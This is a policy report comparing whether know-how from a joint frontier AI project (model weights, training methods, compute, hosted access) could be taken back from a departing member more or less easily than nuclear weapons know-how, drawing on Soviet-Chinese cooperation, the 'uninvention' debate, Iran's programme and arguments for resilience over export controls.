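# Whether Frontier AI Know-How Is More or Less Recallable Than Nuclear Weapons Know-How

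## What it means to recall know-how

When states develop a strategic technology together, sometimes one of them later leaves or its partners push it out. The remaining members can stop sharing from that day on, but this does not remove what the departing state has already learned. They may well want that know-how back, or at least want to make it useless to that state. Recalling know-how means making shared know-how unusable by the party that received it. States have faced this problem with nuclear weapons. This report is about whether a joint project to build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) would face it in a milder or a worse form.

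At least one proposal for such a project allows members to leave. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a partnership in which the United States and allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and Canada would jointly buy a large cluster of AI chips and train a frontier model on it. The United States would probably consult its allies but make the final decisions itself. An unhappy ally could complain or leave. If it left after five years, it might already have had engineers inside the project, a copy of the trained model on its territory, and a good idea of which techniques had worked.

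The worry about recalling know-how comes from nuclear cooperation, where a state could stop its deliveries but not undo its teaching. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build a nuclear industry, and in 1957 it promised help with the weapon itself, including a teaching model of an atomic bomb. As the alliance soured, Moscow withheld the model in 1959 and had brought its last nuclear specialists home by late August 1960, as Shen and Xia recount in *Between Aid and Restriction* (2012), a study of Chinese and Russian archives. The specialists took important blueprints with them, but the Chinese engineers they had trained stayed, as did some documents that individual Soviet experts left with their colleagues. China tested a bomb in October 1964.

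### Three forms of recall

A state can lose the use of what it learned because it has to give something back, because it can no longer get something it needs, or because time has passed. These three categories are a working tool for this comparison and are not standard in either field.

The simplest form of recall is the return of an object. The departing state hands back or destroys something such as a machine, drawing, computer file or chip, and its former partners check that it has done so. The blueprints that went back to the Soviet Union are an example. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has a clause of this kind for AI. A withdrawing state would give 12 months' notice and remove its large chip clusters under the supervision of the agreement's own bodies. Return is useful only to the extent that inspectors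 can be sure no copy stays behind, and they can be sure of this much more easily for a reactor than for a drawing.

Denying a needed input leaves the know-how in place but withholds something the holder needs to use it. A bomb design is of little use to a state without uranium or plutonium of the right grade, and a trained AI model is of little use to a state without chips to run it on. The draft treaty also relies on denial. The stated aim of its withdrawal clause is to let the other parties certify that the departing state will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous systems. That state's engineers would still know how to train a model, but they would no longer have the chips to do it. The same act can therefore count as both a return of the chips and a denial of an input the engineers need to use their knowledge.

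Loss of value with time is an odder kind of recall because nobody has to do anything to cause it. One cause is that skills fade. Mackenzie and Spinardi argue in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article, that the practical skill of designing and building nuclear weapons dies with the people who have it unless they pass it on to a new generation. Know-how can also lose value because everyone else moves ahead. Engineers who stop practising can do less than they once could, whereas a state with an outdated AI model can still do everything it could on the day it left, and only its relative position has worsened. Whether that counts as recall depends on what its former partners feared. The model's ageing may be enough for them if they feared losing a lead, but it doesn't help if they feared a particular ability that is still dangerous.

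Recall also comes in degrees, which are most naturally measured by delay. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis judges that a lack of hands-on experience will probably not stop a secret bomb programme, but will make it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. Dennis values the extra time because analysts and policymakers can use it to think and act. Partial recall of AI know-how would be valuable for the same reason, and one can measure it by the time and money the departing state would need to get back to where it was.

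### Knowledge on paper and knowledge in people

How know-how can be recalled depends on whether it exists on paper or only in people. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) borrows two definitions from MacKenzie and Spinardi. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it without ever meeting. Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgement that people gain by practice and pass on mainly by working together. The idea goes back to the chemist Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Riding a bicycle is the usual example.

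In the 1930s, Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms, but physicists elsewhere often could not build one without help from one of Lawrence's students. According to Dennis, even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimentalists of the time, brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success when he set out to build one in Washington.

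Some of what people call tacit knowledge is knowledge they could write down but haven't. Carrigan gives a nuclear example. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information about centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but a significant number of their centrifuges went out of balance and destroyed themselves. It took the engineers some time to find out why. Technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and the traces of sweat and skin they left were enough to unbalance a rotor spinning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. The remedy was to wear fabric gloves, which is easy to explain in a sentence once someone has discovered it.

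The amount of tacit knowledge a field demands also changes over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first, it worked in a laboratory only if a technician there had a particular skill at it. Later, manufacturers built that skill into a machine that laboratories could buy and train their staff to use.

### What the know-how consists of

Nuclear weapons know-how, taken broadly, has four components: documents, such as blueprints, specifications and technical reports; the tacit knowledge of the people who enrich uranium, machine plutonium and assemble weapons; equipment, such as reactors, centrifuges and enrichment plants; and fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon requires. Equipment and material are included, though they are not strictly knowledge, because a state needs them to act on its knowledge and because they are what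 a supplier can most easily withhold. Carrigan points out, however, that people with the right expertise can make more material even if the outside world cuts off the supply completely.

A modern AI model is a very large network of simple processing units, and its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them, which are numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically. Developers feed the network examples from a huge collection of text, images or other data. When the output is wrong, a training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write. In post-training,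 the next stage, developers refine the model on narrower material and reward it for good answers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Running a trained model to answer a user's question is called inference. The weights no longer change, and the chips pass the question through the network to work out an answer. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, though newer models that reason in steps before replying use considerably more than models that don't. The computing work in both training and inference is usually called compute, as are the chips that supply it.

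A training run produces a file containing the weights. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without further help from its developer. The developer can also keep the file on its own machines and let others send the model questions over a network, which is called hosted access. Belfield considers both options for the allied project. Members could get hosted access from a central provider, which is better for security. Or the project could transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member state, which could then adapt the model to their own purposes. Belfield compares the transfer to a central enrichment plant shipping reactor fuel to power stations in several countries, and adds that somebody would have to monitor the licence holders to prevent copying.

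The choice greatly affects recall. A provider can end hosted access by closing an account. Open-weight models have weights that anyone can download, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that developers cannot recall these weights after release. A joint project that gave its members the weights would fall between these cases, since the partners would at least know who they had given copies to.

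Developers with only hosted access to a model can still copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate the stronger model's outputs, without needing its weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation requires a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but catching up may be enough for a departing state.

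The other parts of the AI list are data, tacit knowledge and training methods. Data means the examples a model trains on, which can take a lot of labour to collect and clean. Tacit knowledge, as in physics, is the judgement of people who have done the work before. Training methods are the techniques, code, data choices and settings that developers use to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, published by the American research organisation RAND, calls these methods "algorithmic insights". The term also covers ways of running a finished model more efficiently or getting better answers out of it, but excludes weights, raw data and compute.

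### Using a model and building one

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish between weights and methods, a difference that affects what a departing state would gain. A state with the weights can run and adapt the model at once, without further research, but it has only that one model. Methods don't provide a model, but they let a state build successive generations of new ones if it also has the chips, data and engineers.

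Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer, shows the difference. If a rival had learned the core of this technique before its inventors published it, that knowledge would not have given the rival a model to run, but it could have greatly improved every language model the rival later trained.

RAND drew the distinction with theft and leaks in mind, but it also applies to partners who part on bad terms, because it depends on what the holder has, not how the holder got it. If anything, a former partner is better placed than a thief, because it may also employ people who have used the methods. The distinction is not absolute, since someone who has the weights can work out from them some of the techniques used to make the model.

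Receiving a weights file is roughly like receiving a finished warhead rather than the design for one. But a warhead works only once, while the holder of a weights file can copy it and run it as often as their chips allow.

The table below lists the step or process that could apply to each component under each of the three forms of recall, whether or not it would succeed. A dash means that the form has nothing to act on.

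| Component | Return of a thing | Denial of a needed input | Loss of value with time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear** | | | |
| Documents | Collect the papers | Withhold equipment and fissile material | Better designs appear |
| Tacit knowledge | – | Withhold equipment and fissile material | Skilled people retire without successors |
| Equipment | Remove the machines | Withhold spare parts and uranium | Machines wear out |
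| Fissile material | Ship it back | Stop further deliveries | – |
| **AI** | | | |
| Model weights | Delete every copy | Withhold the chips to run them | Newer models overtake the old one |
| Training methods | Delete code and documents | Withhold chips and data | Better methods appear, or others find the same ones |
| Tacit knowledge | – | Withhold the chips to practise on | Working practice moves on |
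| Data | Delete the files | Withhold the chips to train on them | The data go stale |
| Compute | Remove the chips | Stop sales of new chips | Newer chips outperform the old |
| Hosted access | Delete saved outputs | Close the accounts | Saved outputs go stale |

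## How far nuclear weapons know-how can be taken back or lost

People disagree about how long nuclear weapons know-how lasts. The more common view is that nobody can uninvent the bomb, because the physics is in textbooks, much of the engineering has leaked over the decades, and a state that has once learned to build a weapon can always do it again. If so, a supplier that regrets its help can hope to recover only materials and machines. The rival view is that textbooks and blueprints leave out much of what a weapons laboratory knows, and that this knowledge is lost when people stop practising it. Some know-how would then disappear without anyone taking it back, but only over decades, and nobody could direct the loss at a particular state.

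### Rights of return

Suppliers write some rights of recall into their agreements. Section 123 of the U.S. Atomic Energy Act, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, sets the terms another government must accept before the United States will cooperate with it on nuclear energy. Among other terms, the United States must have the right to demand back any nuclear materials and equipment it has supplied, and any plutonium or enriched uranium the partner has produced with them. It can use this right if the partner explodes a nuclear device, or ends or breaks an agreement that provides for safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that nuclear material isn't going into weapons.

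A dispute with the United States is not enough to trigger the right of return. The Act does not require the return clause in agreements with states that already have nuclear weapons, or in certain defence agreements, and the president can exempt a partner from it on national security grounds. Even where the right exists, using it may mean persuading a state that has just tested a bomb to give back its reactors.

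The return clause covers materials and equipment but does not mention knowledge. The Act's category for know-how, "sensitive nuclear technology", appears in neighbouring clauses instead. Under one, the partner promises not to use the technology for explosives or any other military purpose. Under another, the partner accepts that any plant or material it makes with the technology will be subject to the same requirements as supplied goods, which on the face of it include the right of return. Under American law, then, an engineer who has learned to run an enrichment plant has nothing to hand back, but a plant the engineer later builds at home might be returnable, at least on paper.

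The Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which the main exporting governments coordinate their rules, also relies on promises. According to the group's account, *INFCIRC/539/Revision 9*, suppliers should authorise a transfer only after the recipient's government has given formal assurances. In the 2011 guidelines circulated by the IAEA as *INFCIRC/254/Rev.10/Part 1*, which the group has since revised, these assurances cover non-explosive use, lasting safeguards and the transfer of goods to third countries. Separate guidelines cover items with both nuclear and ordinary uses, including software and technology. All of these assurances concern the recipient's future behaviour, so they are most useful while the recipient still wants to buy from the suppliers.

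A state can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most of the world's states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article X, which Nielsen and Simpson (2004) quote, lets a member withdraw if the member itself decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and name the events. The withdrawal clause contains no requirement to return what the state acquired while it was a member.

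Bilateral agreements partly fill this gap. Under section 123, a partner guarantees that safeguards on American-supplied materials and equipment will continue for as long as it holds them, even if the cooperation agreement ends. If the partner also ended its safeguards agreement while withdrawing from the treaty, its former suppliers would have a legal right to demand the hardware back. They would have three months to do so, but would have no comparable claim to anything the partner's engineers had learned.

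### From a design to a weapon

The best evidence that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented is that outsiders can design one. American officials once commissioned a secret test of this, the Nth Country Experiment, at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California. The laboratory asked three physicists who had just finished their doctorates, chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. They succeeded, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*.

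MacKenzie and Spinardi, the leading advocates of the rival view, also accept that much of the explicit knowledge is irrevocably public. They say so in the scholarly article that MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, which was the basis for their 1995 newspaper piece. Their argument is about how much work it takes to turn a design into a weapon, and their first example is the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, which built the original bombs.

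The physicists who planned Los Alamos expected an easy job. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, warned a friend not to join because putting a bomb together would be simple once the plutonium arrived. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the site provided for 38 theorists, experimentalists and assistants, plus five secretaries. Within three years the technical staff numbered around 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but most of the surprises were in engineering. Tasks that had looked like routine workshop jobs required methods that the staff had to invent.

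If written knowledge were enough to build a bomb, later programmes should have been much quicker, since their scientists knew that a bomb was possible and some programmes had detailed descriptions of one. The table gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates for the programmes they could date with most confidence.

| Programme | Began | First test or weapon | Years | Contact with an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier design |
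|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Unclear | Unclear |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Unclear | Unclear |

None of the later programmes was faster than the first, but all of them succeeded. Britain built a bomb after the United States stopped sharing nuclear information with it in 1946, and China built one after its Soviet advisers left in 1960. France and, by wide agreement, Israel also built nuclear weapons.

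The dates alone are weak evidence about skill, because producing fissile material has usually taken far more money and labour than designing the weapon, and few later programmes could spend as freely as wartime America. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry in a country wrecked by war. The Soviet designers' accounts of their own work are stronger evidence. They had a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for Moscow at Los Alamos, and they set out to copy it. Yuli Khariton, who led the design team, asked for 70 people. Officials questioned why the team needed so many, but it eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later judged that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because the team still had to repeat the calculations and tests.

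Livermore looks like a better experiment, because it opened in 1952 with full access to Los Alamos's files, in the same country and with the same supply of material. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed badly, and the first left the tower under the bomb standing. It had no success until 1955. But poor relations between the two laboratories limited face-to-face help, and Livermore had deliberately chosen novel designs, so its failures may reflect the novelty of the designs as much as the designers' inexperience. MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge that the first tests of the foreign programmes all seem to have worked. This counts against their argument, because it is hard to explain if design skill is as tied to a particular laboratory as Livermore's failures suggest.

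Pakistan may be the closest thing to a controlled case. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the complete design of a tested bomb, and Dennis cites news reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Pakistan still needed several years to master the design, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi. If both claims about China are true, Pakistan had the design and the material at the same time, and missing skill is the most natural explanation for the delay. Dennis concludes that China's help made very little difference to Pakistan's speed. However, the evidence is second-hand, and Pakistan's government has never opened the programme to historians.

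### What experienced designers know

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that their knowledge had not moved into software, even though they had computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate an explosion. The programs left out major pieces of physics, and the designers regarded a prediction as pretty good if the measured force of a test came within 25 per cent of it. They relied on judgement to decide when to believe the computer.

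That judgement took years to acquire. Interviewees estimated that a new designer with a relevant physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully proficient. One designer tried to write everything down in a classified textbook but found the subject too fluid. In the late 1980s the United States had about fifty good designers by one count and about seventy by another. They taught newcomers by working beside them, and a panel of senior colleagues reviewed every design before it went into production.

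These interviewees had an interest in the answer. The United States was moving towards a ban on nuclear tests, and many designers opposed it, partly by arguing that only experts with testing experience could be trusted with the arsenal. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this. They also note that their interviewees had spent their careers on compact, highly refined warheads with little margin for error, whereas a large, simple bomb has a wider margin. The interviews are good evidence that a state could lose the ability to build an advanced arsenal, but much weaker evidence about a first crude weapon, which is what suppliers usually fear from a lapsed partner.

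MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented". If everyone stopped designing and making them for a long time, say two generations, the tacit knowledge might disappear with the people who held it. A later generation could still rebuild the bomb, but copying the remaining drawings and relics would not be enough. They would have to reinvent much of the work, and inspectors might well catch them before they finished.

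Mackenzie and Spinardi qualify the thesis in several ways. A state that knows the bomb is possible will persist where the pioneers might have given up, and it can skip some dead ends. The Soviet team could safely concentrate on plutonium at first because the Americans had disclosed that it worked. Skills also carry over from neighbouring fields, especially nuclear power but also conventional explosives. A state or group content with a crude device might avoid much of the difficulty, and their newspaper article mentions that South Africa's small programme took such short cuts to some extent. They therefore still regard control of fissile material as the main barrier.

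The thesis also depends on a pause in the work, but a state that has broken with its partners to build a bomb will keep practising. Its engineers may be clumsy at first, but they will be better in five years than they were when their foreign colleagues left. A country that has disarmed may plausibly lose its know-how through disuse, but relying on such a loss is unlikely to work against a former partner that intends to continue.

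### Slower, but seldom stopped

In 2007 Sims, writing from Los Alamos, criticised the uninvention thesis for treating weapons knowledge as a single thing that can be lost completely. Sims argued that the knowledge is spread over many specialisms and changes more than it disappears.

Some of the 1995 evidence fits this description well. Nuclear weapons organisations lose and replace small pieces of know-how all the time. Machinists, explosives makers and assembly workers all had skills that the designers lacked, and production workers learned to fill the gaps that even the fullest specifications left. When a supplier closed or a material became unavailable, somebody had to find a substitute and decide whether it was close enough. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore assessed 150 to 200 reports a month for each type of weapon about parts with nicks and scratches.

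If Sims is right, waiting for a generation to retire is an even less promising way to recall know-how, because the remaining specialists can often rebuild the missing piece. But partners in a joint programme would have some reason for hope, because a visiting engineer who has worked in one or two of the specialisms does not take home the rest. What a departing state can do will depend on which jobs its people held and whether together they cover the whole process.

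Dennis expects missing tacit knowledge to delay a programme more than stop it. A country with enough money and time, a civil nuclear industry and a firm decision to put the bomb first will be difficult to stop, and Dennis gives North Korea as an example. Without these, even generous help may achieve little. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who ran a smuggling network, apparently offered Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, but it is not clear who in Libya could have operated it. Even if all the equipment had arrived, Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill needed to use it.

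Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was held back by both lack of skill and denial of material. It lasted around a decade and employed as many as 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, according to MacKenzie's 1997 article in the London Review of Books. Iraq could buy much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies, yet it had no bomb when war came in 1991. MacKenzie attributes this to the time Iraq needed to learn to use what it had bought. That is probably part of the reason, but Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which left it with the harder route of enriching uranium. Nobody can say how far Iraq would have got if it had faced only one of these obstacles.

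The delay caused by a missing skill varies enormously. Iranian technicians ruined a number of centrifuges by assembling them with bare hands, which by Carrigan's estimate probably set Iran back some weeks. A colleague who had built centrifuges before could have warned them in a minute. Pakistan struggled with the Chinese design for years. A supplier that withholds its experts can count on some delay, but it cannot know in advance how much.

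### What perishes in storage

Nuclear weapons deteriorate more predictably than the know-how to build them. Even a simple nuclear weapon can contain several thousand parts, and many of them corrode, decompose or need regular replacement. After the Soviet Union broke up, hydrogen gas began to collect inside some unmaintained warheads in Ukraine, and Ukrainian officers had to call in Russian specialists. MacKenzie argues in the London Review of Books that a weapon hidden for twenty years without maintenance would not work properly.

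Modern warheads also depend on tritium, a radioactive gas that makes them more powerful for their size. Half of any stock decays in a little over twelve years, and new supplies come from nuclear reactors, which inspectors can monitor. Early bombs relied on polonium, which is also made in reactors and has a half-life of about four and a half months. Finished weapons that a state inherits or keeps will therefore deteriorate unless it can make these materials.

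Plutonium and enriched uranium last far longer, and they are the ingredients a new nuclear state finds hardest to get. They are also hard to account for. In 1997 the United States could not find 2.8 tons of plutonium that should have been in its arsenal. Nobody seriously suspected theft, and poor bookkeeping was the most likely cause, but a country with records that poor could hardly prove that it had returned everything. Suppliers' strongest recall power is the right to demand the return of fissile material, and even that right depends on records good enough to show what is missing.

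### The experts who stayed at home

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States feared that unpaid Soviet weapons scientists would sell their skills to states that wanted a bomb, so it funded programmes to give them peaceful work. Carrigan, writing in 2007, reports that these programmes had made slow progress but that the mass exodus to hostile states never came. Many scientists left, but they went to the West, even though Libya, North Korea and Pakistan were all working on nuclear weapons then and presumably needed the expertise.

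Carrigan's explanation is that states almost never build a bomb with hired foreigners. They educate their own scientists, send some to train in foreign laboratories early in the programme, and bring them home. South Africa did this in the 1950s and 1960s. Waldo Stumpf, who later ran its Atomic Energy Board, trained on a German reactor programme at Karlsruhe, and five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Most of what they studied abroad was peaceful. By 2003, while the world worried about Russian scientists leaving, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites.

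The pattern has exceptions. Dennis describes reports that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach one specialised part of the work. But one scientist teaching capable local engineers is still closer to training than to a hired workforce, and the case shows how much a country needs its own people who can learn the work.

Nuclear cooperation has mostly spread skill through foreign trainees who then returned home, which makes the know-how hard to take back. A government can offer its own experts jobs, monitor their travel and forbid them to work for a rival, but it lacks this control over another country's citizens. Training them is usually the partner country's reason for joining.

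### Iran after the strikes

In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme, in an attempt to remove nuclear know-how by force. The IAEA reported extensive damage at several sites, including Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and press reports put the number of nuclear scientists killed at 14 or more. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, concludes that the attacks damaged the sites but destroyed little of what Iranians had learned.

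Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, argued at the time that losing senior scientists would seriously damage Iran's ability to rebuild. Independent nuclear experts pointed out that Iran had other scientists who could continue the work, although it would take time to replace the most experienced. Both sides expected a delay but disagreed about its length. That depends on how many people the dead scientists had trained and how closely they had worked together, and outsiders can only guess at both.

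Agahi cites the killing of the senior nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020 as a precedent. Iran's parliament responded with a law that required the government to enrich uranium to 20 per cent, use more advanced centrifuges and restrict some inspections unless it got relief from sanctions. The episode shows that Iran still had enough skilled people to expand enrichment, and that killing an expert can make a government more determined to use those who remain. It is weak evidence of how far Fakhrizadeh's death set back any work on the weapon itself, because enrichment was already the best-established part of the programme.

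As an alternative, Agahi recommends what Washington did with the former Soviet laboratories: accept that scientists will remember what they know, and give them reasons to use it for something else. Carrigan found that the exodus of scientists didn't happen even though the job programmes were slow, so the programmes may not have been what prevented it. The approach also needs a government that will let foreigners employ its weapons experts. Russia's did in the 1990s, when it was short of money and on fairly good terms with the United States. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats lasting disarmament as the unmaking of a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs about what the weapons are for. Outsiders can bomb the buildings in such a system, but the country's own government has to dismantle most of the rest.

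The attacks also made it harder to find out what remained. The IAEA eventually withdrew its inspectors from Iran because the fighting had made their work unsafe. Inspectors with access can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, although they have never been able to measure skill. Without access they cannot check the machines or the material either, so outsiders have little means of testing Iranian state media's claims about what the country has kept or rebuilt, or its adversaries' claims about what they destroyed.

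## The case that AI know-how is harder to recall

Some argue that AI know-how would be harder to recall than nuclear know-how because AI has no ingredient like uranium or plutonium that a supplier could withhold. On this view, a state that leaves with the software has most of what it needs and can eventually find the rest elsewhere.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, set out the underlying argument in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (June 2025). They were answering people such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have held up the IAEA as a model for governing AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, calls the nuclear comparison ubiquitous in government rhetoric, policy debates and the media.

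Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in the breadth of its uses, in how far anyone can control access to its inputs, and in how its strategic value grows. They are writing about whether governments can stop AI from spreading, but their argument also bears on whether a government can recall it from a former partner, because a supplier that controls no essential input before a break has nothing to withhold afterward.

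### A technology with many uses

The bomb is the most important geopolitical use of nuclear fission, and nuclear power, according to Horowitz and Kahn, supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with uses in almost every part of an economy. Horowitz and Kahn expect most of these uses to be commercial, or military but not in weapons, such as software that helps commanders make decisions. A state that had built a shared model into its banks, hospitals and ministries would resist giving it up much more than a state would resist closing one weapons laboratory.

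Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that generality is what matters. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, they point out that nuclear and chemical technologies also have civilian uses, yet states have regulated them by treaty. They argue that AI differs because its civilian and military uses are deeply entangled and look almost identical from outside. An inspector checking an AI model might have to see the algorithms, the training data and the ways the state uses the model, and so might learn both commercial and military secrets, whereas an inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the host country's army.

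Vaynman and Volpe write about arms control, but the problem they describe would be at least as bad for a clause requiring the return of a model. The former partners would need to search the departing state's computers for leftover copies just when the two sides had stopped trusting each other. This is a better reason to expect recall to be difficult than the number of things AI can do.

### Excludability

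Horowitz and Kahn put most weight on excludability, the extent to which someone can control access to a resource. Fissile material is highly excludable because it is scarce and governments that hold it can refuse to sell it. Horowitz and Kahn describe the whole non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel for nuclear materials. Such a cartel works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere.

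They find no equivalent in AI. Compute comes closest, because one Taiwanese company dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips, one Dutch company makes the machines it relies on, and one American company dominates chip design. But they consider this concentration temporary and point to reports of large-scale smuggling. They also note that better algorithms can raise performance without better chips, and that compute may matter less if training ever larger models stops producing worthwhile gains.

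Economists call software non-rival because any number of people can run the same program at once. By contrast, once one person burns a kilogram of uranium in a reactor, nobody else can use it. A non-rival good can still be excludable. The owner of a weights file on a well-guarded server, for example, decides who may use the file. The owner can no longer exclude a partner that has its own copy, so recall depends more on whether a copy has been transferred than on the nature of software.

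### From spread to recall

Applied to a joint project that breaks up, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Trained models and training methods are information, which people can copy perfectly and as often as they like.
2. Copying leaves the original where it was, so a state that hands back one copy may have lost nothing.
3. Developers make money by letting many people use their models, so a state that has left a project will find other sources.
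4. Former partners can withhold inputs such as chips, but this gives the departing state and others a reason to develop substitutes, which will appear in time.
5. Former partners therefore cannot take AI know-how back, and can only delay its use.

The premises about copying are the strongest. They rule out recall by return wherever a state has received the files, because inspectors can weigh plutonium and check the result against records but cannot determine how many copies of a file exist. Publicly releasing an AI model, which anyone can then use and improve, also has no nuclear equivalent, because a finished weapon cannot be published. Gibbons quotes two experts who make this point.

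The premise about profit is weaker than it looks, because a company can sell millions of customers hosted access to its model without giving any of them the weights. A project run by governments might not need customers at all. The premise holds up better for other developers. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that open models released soon after the leading ones may be good enough for most business and criminal purposes, and for core military functions such as intelligence and logistics. If so, a state that left the project could return everything and still download a tolerable replacement.

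That would make recall nearly impossible, but also less important. If the state could have had something almost as good without joining, its partners gave away little by admitting it. Only the know-how that the project had and the public lacked is worth recalling, and the argument from open models does not apply to that know-how.

The premise about substitutes establishes only a delay, which is all Horowitz and Kahn claim for it. In their view, export controls give the controlling country "a window of time before competitors catch up", and it must decide how to use that time. Sytsma (2026), in the RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models why the window closes. Each actor compares what an AI capability is worth to it with the cost of acquiring it. That cost falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more actors find the capability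 worth acquiring. The controls weaken even if the policy stays the same, and enforcing them may require more work than governments can sustain.

Much of that work comes from having more and more actors to watch. If one state leaves a partnership, the remaining members have only that state to watch, so they would avoid part of the problem. But the cost of reaching a given ability would still fall. If they held the state back for two years, it would then need less money and fewer chips to reach the same ability than when it left.

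Even if every premise were true, the five-step argument would support conclusions only about return and denial, not about ageing, the loss of value with time.

### The argument for resilience over denial

If controls only delay the spread of a technology, governments should perhaps spend less effort on them and more on preparing for a world in which others have it. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make this argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 Knight Institute essay. They say non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that is hard to get around. AI, they argue, has no such bottleneck, its core techniques are well known, and a determined state can catch up with the frontier quickly. They think controls can delay this by a few months at most.

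Kapoor and Narayanan also object that enforcement would require governments to restrict open-weight models, then hosted access to capable ones, and perhaps even the movement of researchers between countries. Because these controls would depend on a single chokepoint, one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat them all. Kapoor and Narayanan compare them with the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. The government eventually gave way, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

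The restrictions on encryption showed how awkward it is to treat software as a munition, but court rulings and executive decisions ended them, so their history is partly about what a democracy may do to its own citizens. States that share secrets under a treaty can impose duties on one another's cleared staff that no court would let them impose on the public.

They recommend resilience instead of denial. *AI as Normal Technology*, their longer 2025 essay for the Knight Institute, borrows a definition of resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm. In practice this means rewarding people who find and report software flaws, helping hospitals and power companies defend their networks, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work the same way whether the attacker stole a model, downloaded it or carried it out of a joint project, so they suit a partnership that doubts it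 can recall anything.

Helen Toner makes a similar recommendation in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, but with an important limit. Toner distinguishes two policy aims. One is to keep others from getting a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The other concerns the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at a given time. The best models tend to cost more with each generation, but once someone has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls dramatically.

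Toner illustrates this with an imaginary version of nuclear history in which the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb keeps falling. At first inspectors could watch large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Likewise, controls on a fixed AI capability become more intrusive and less effective every year. Toner would treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" for building defences, and supports modest delays that lengthen it.

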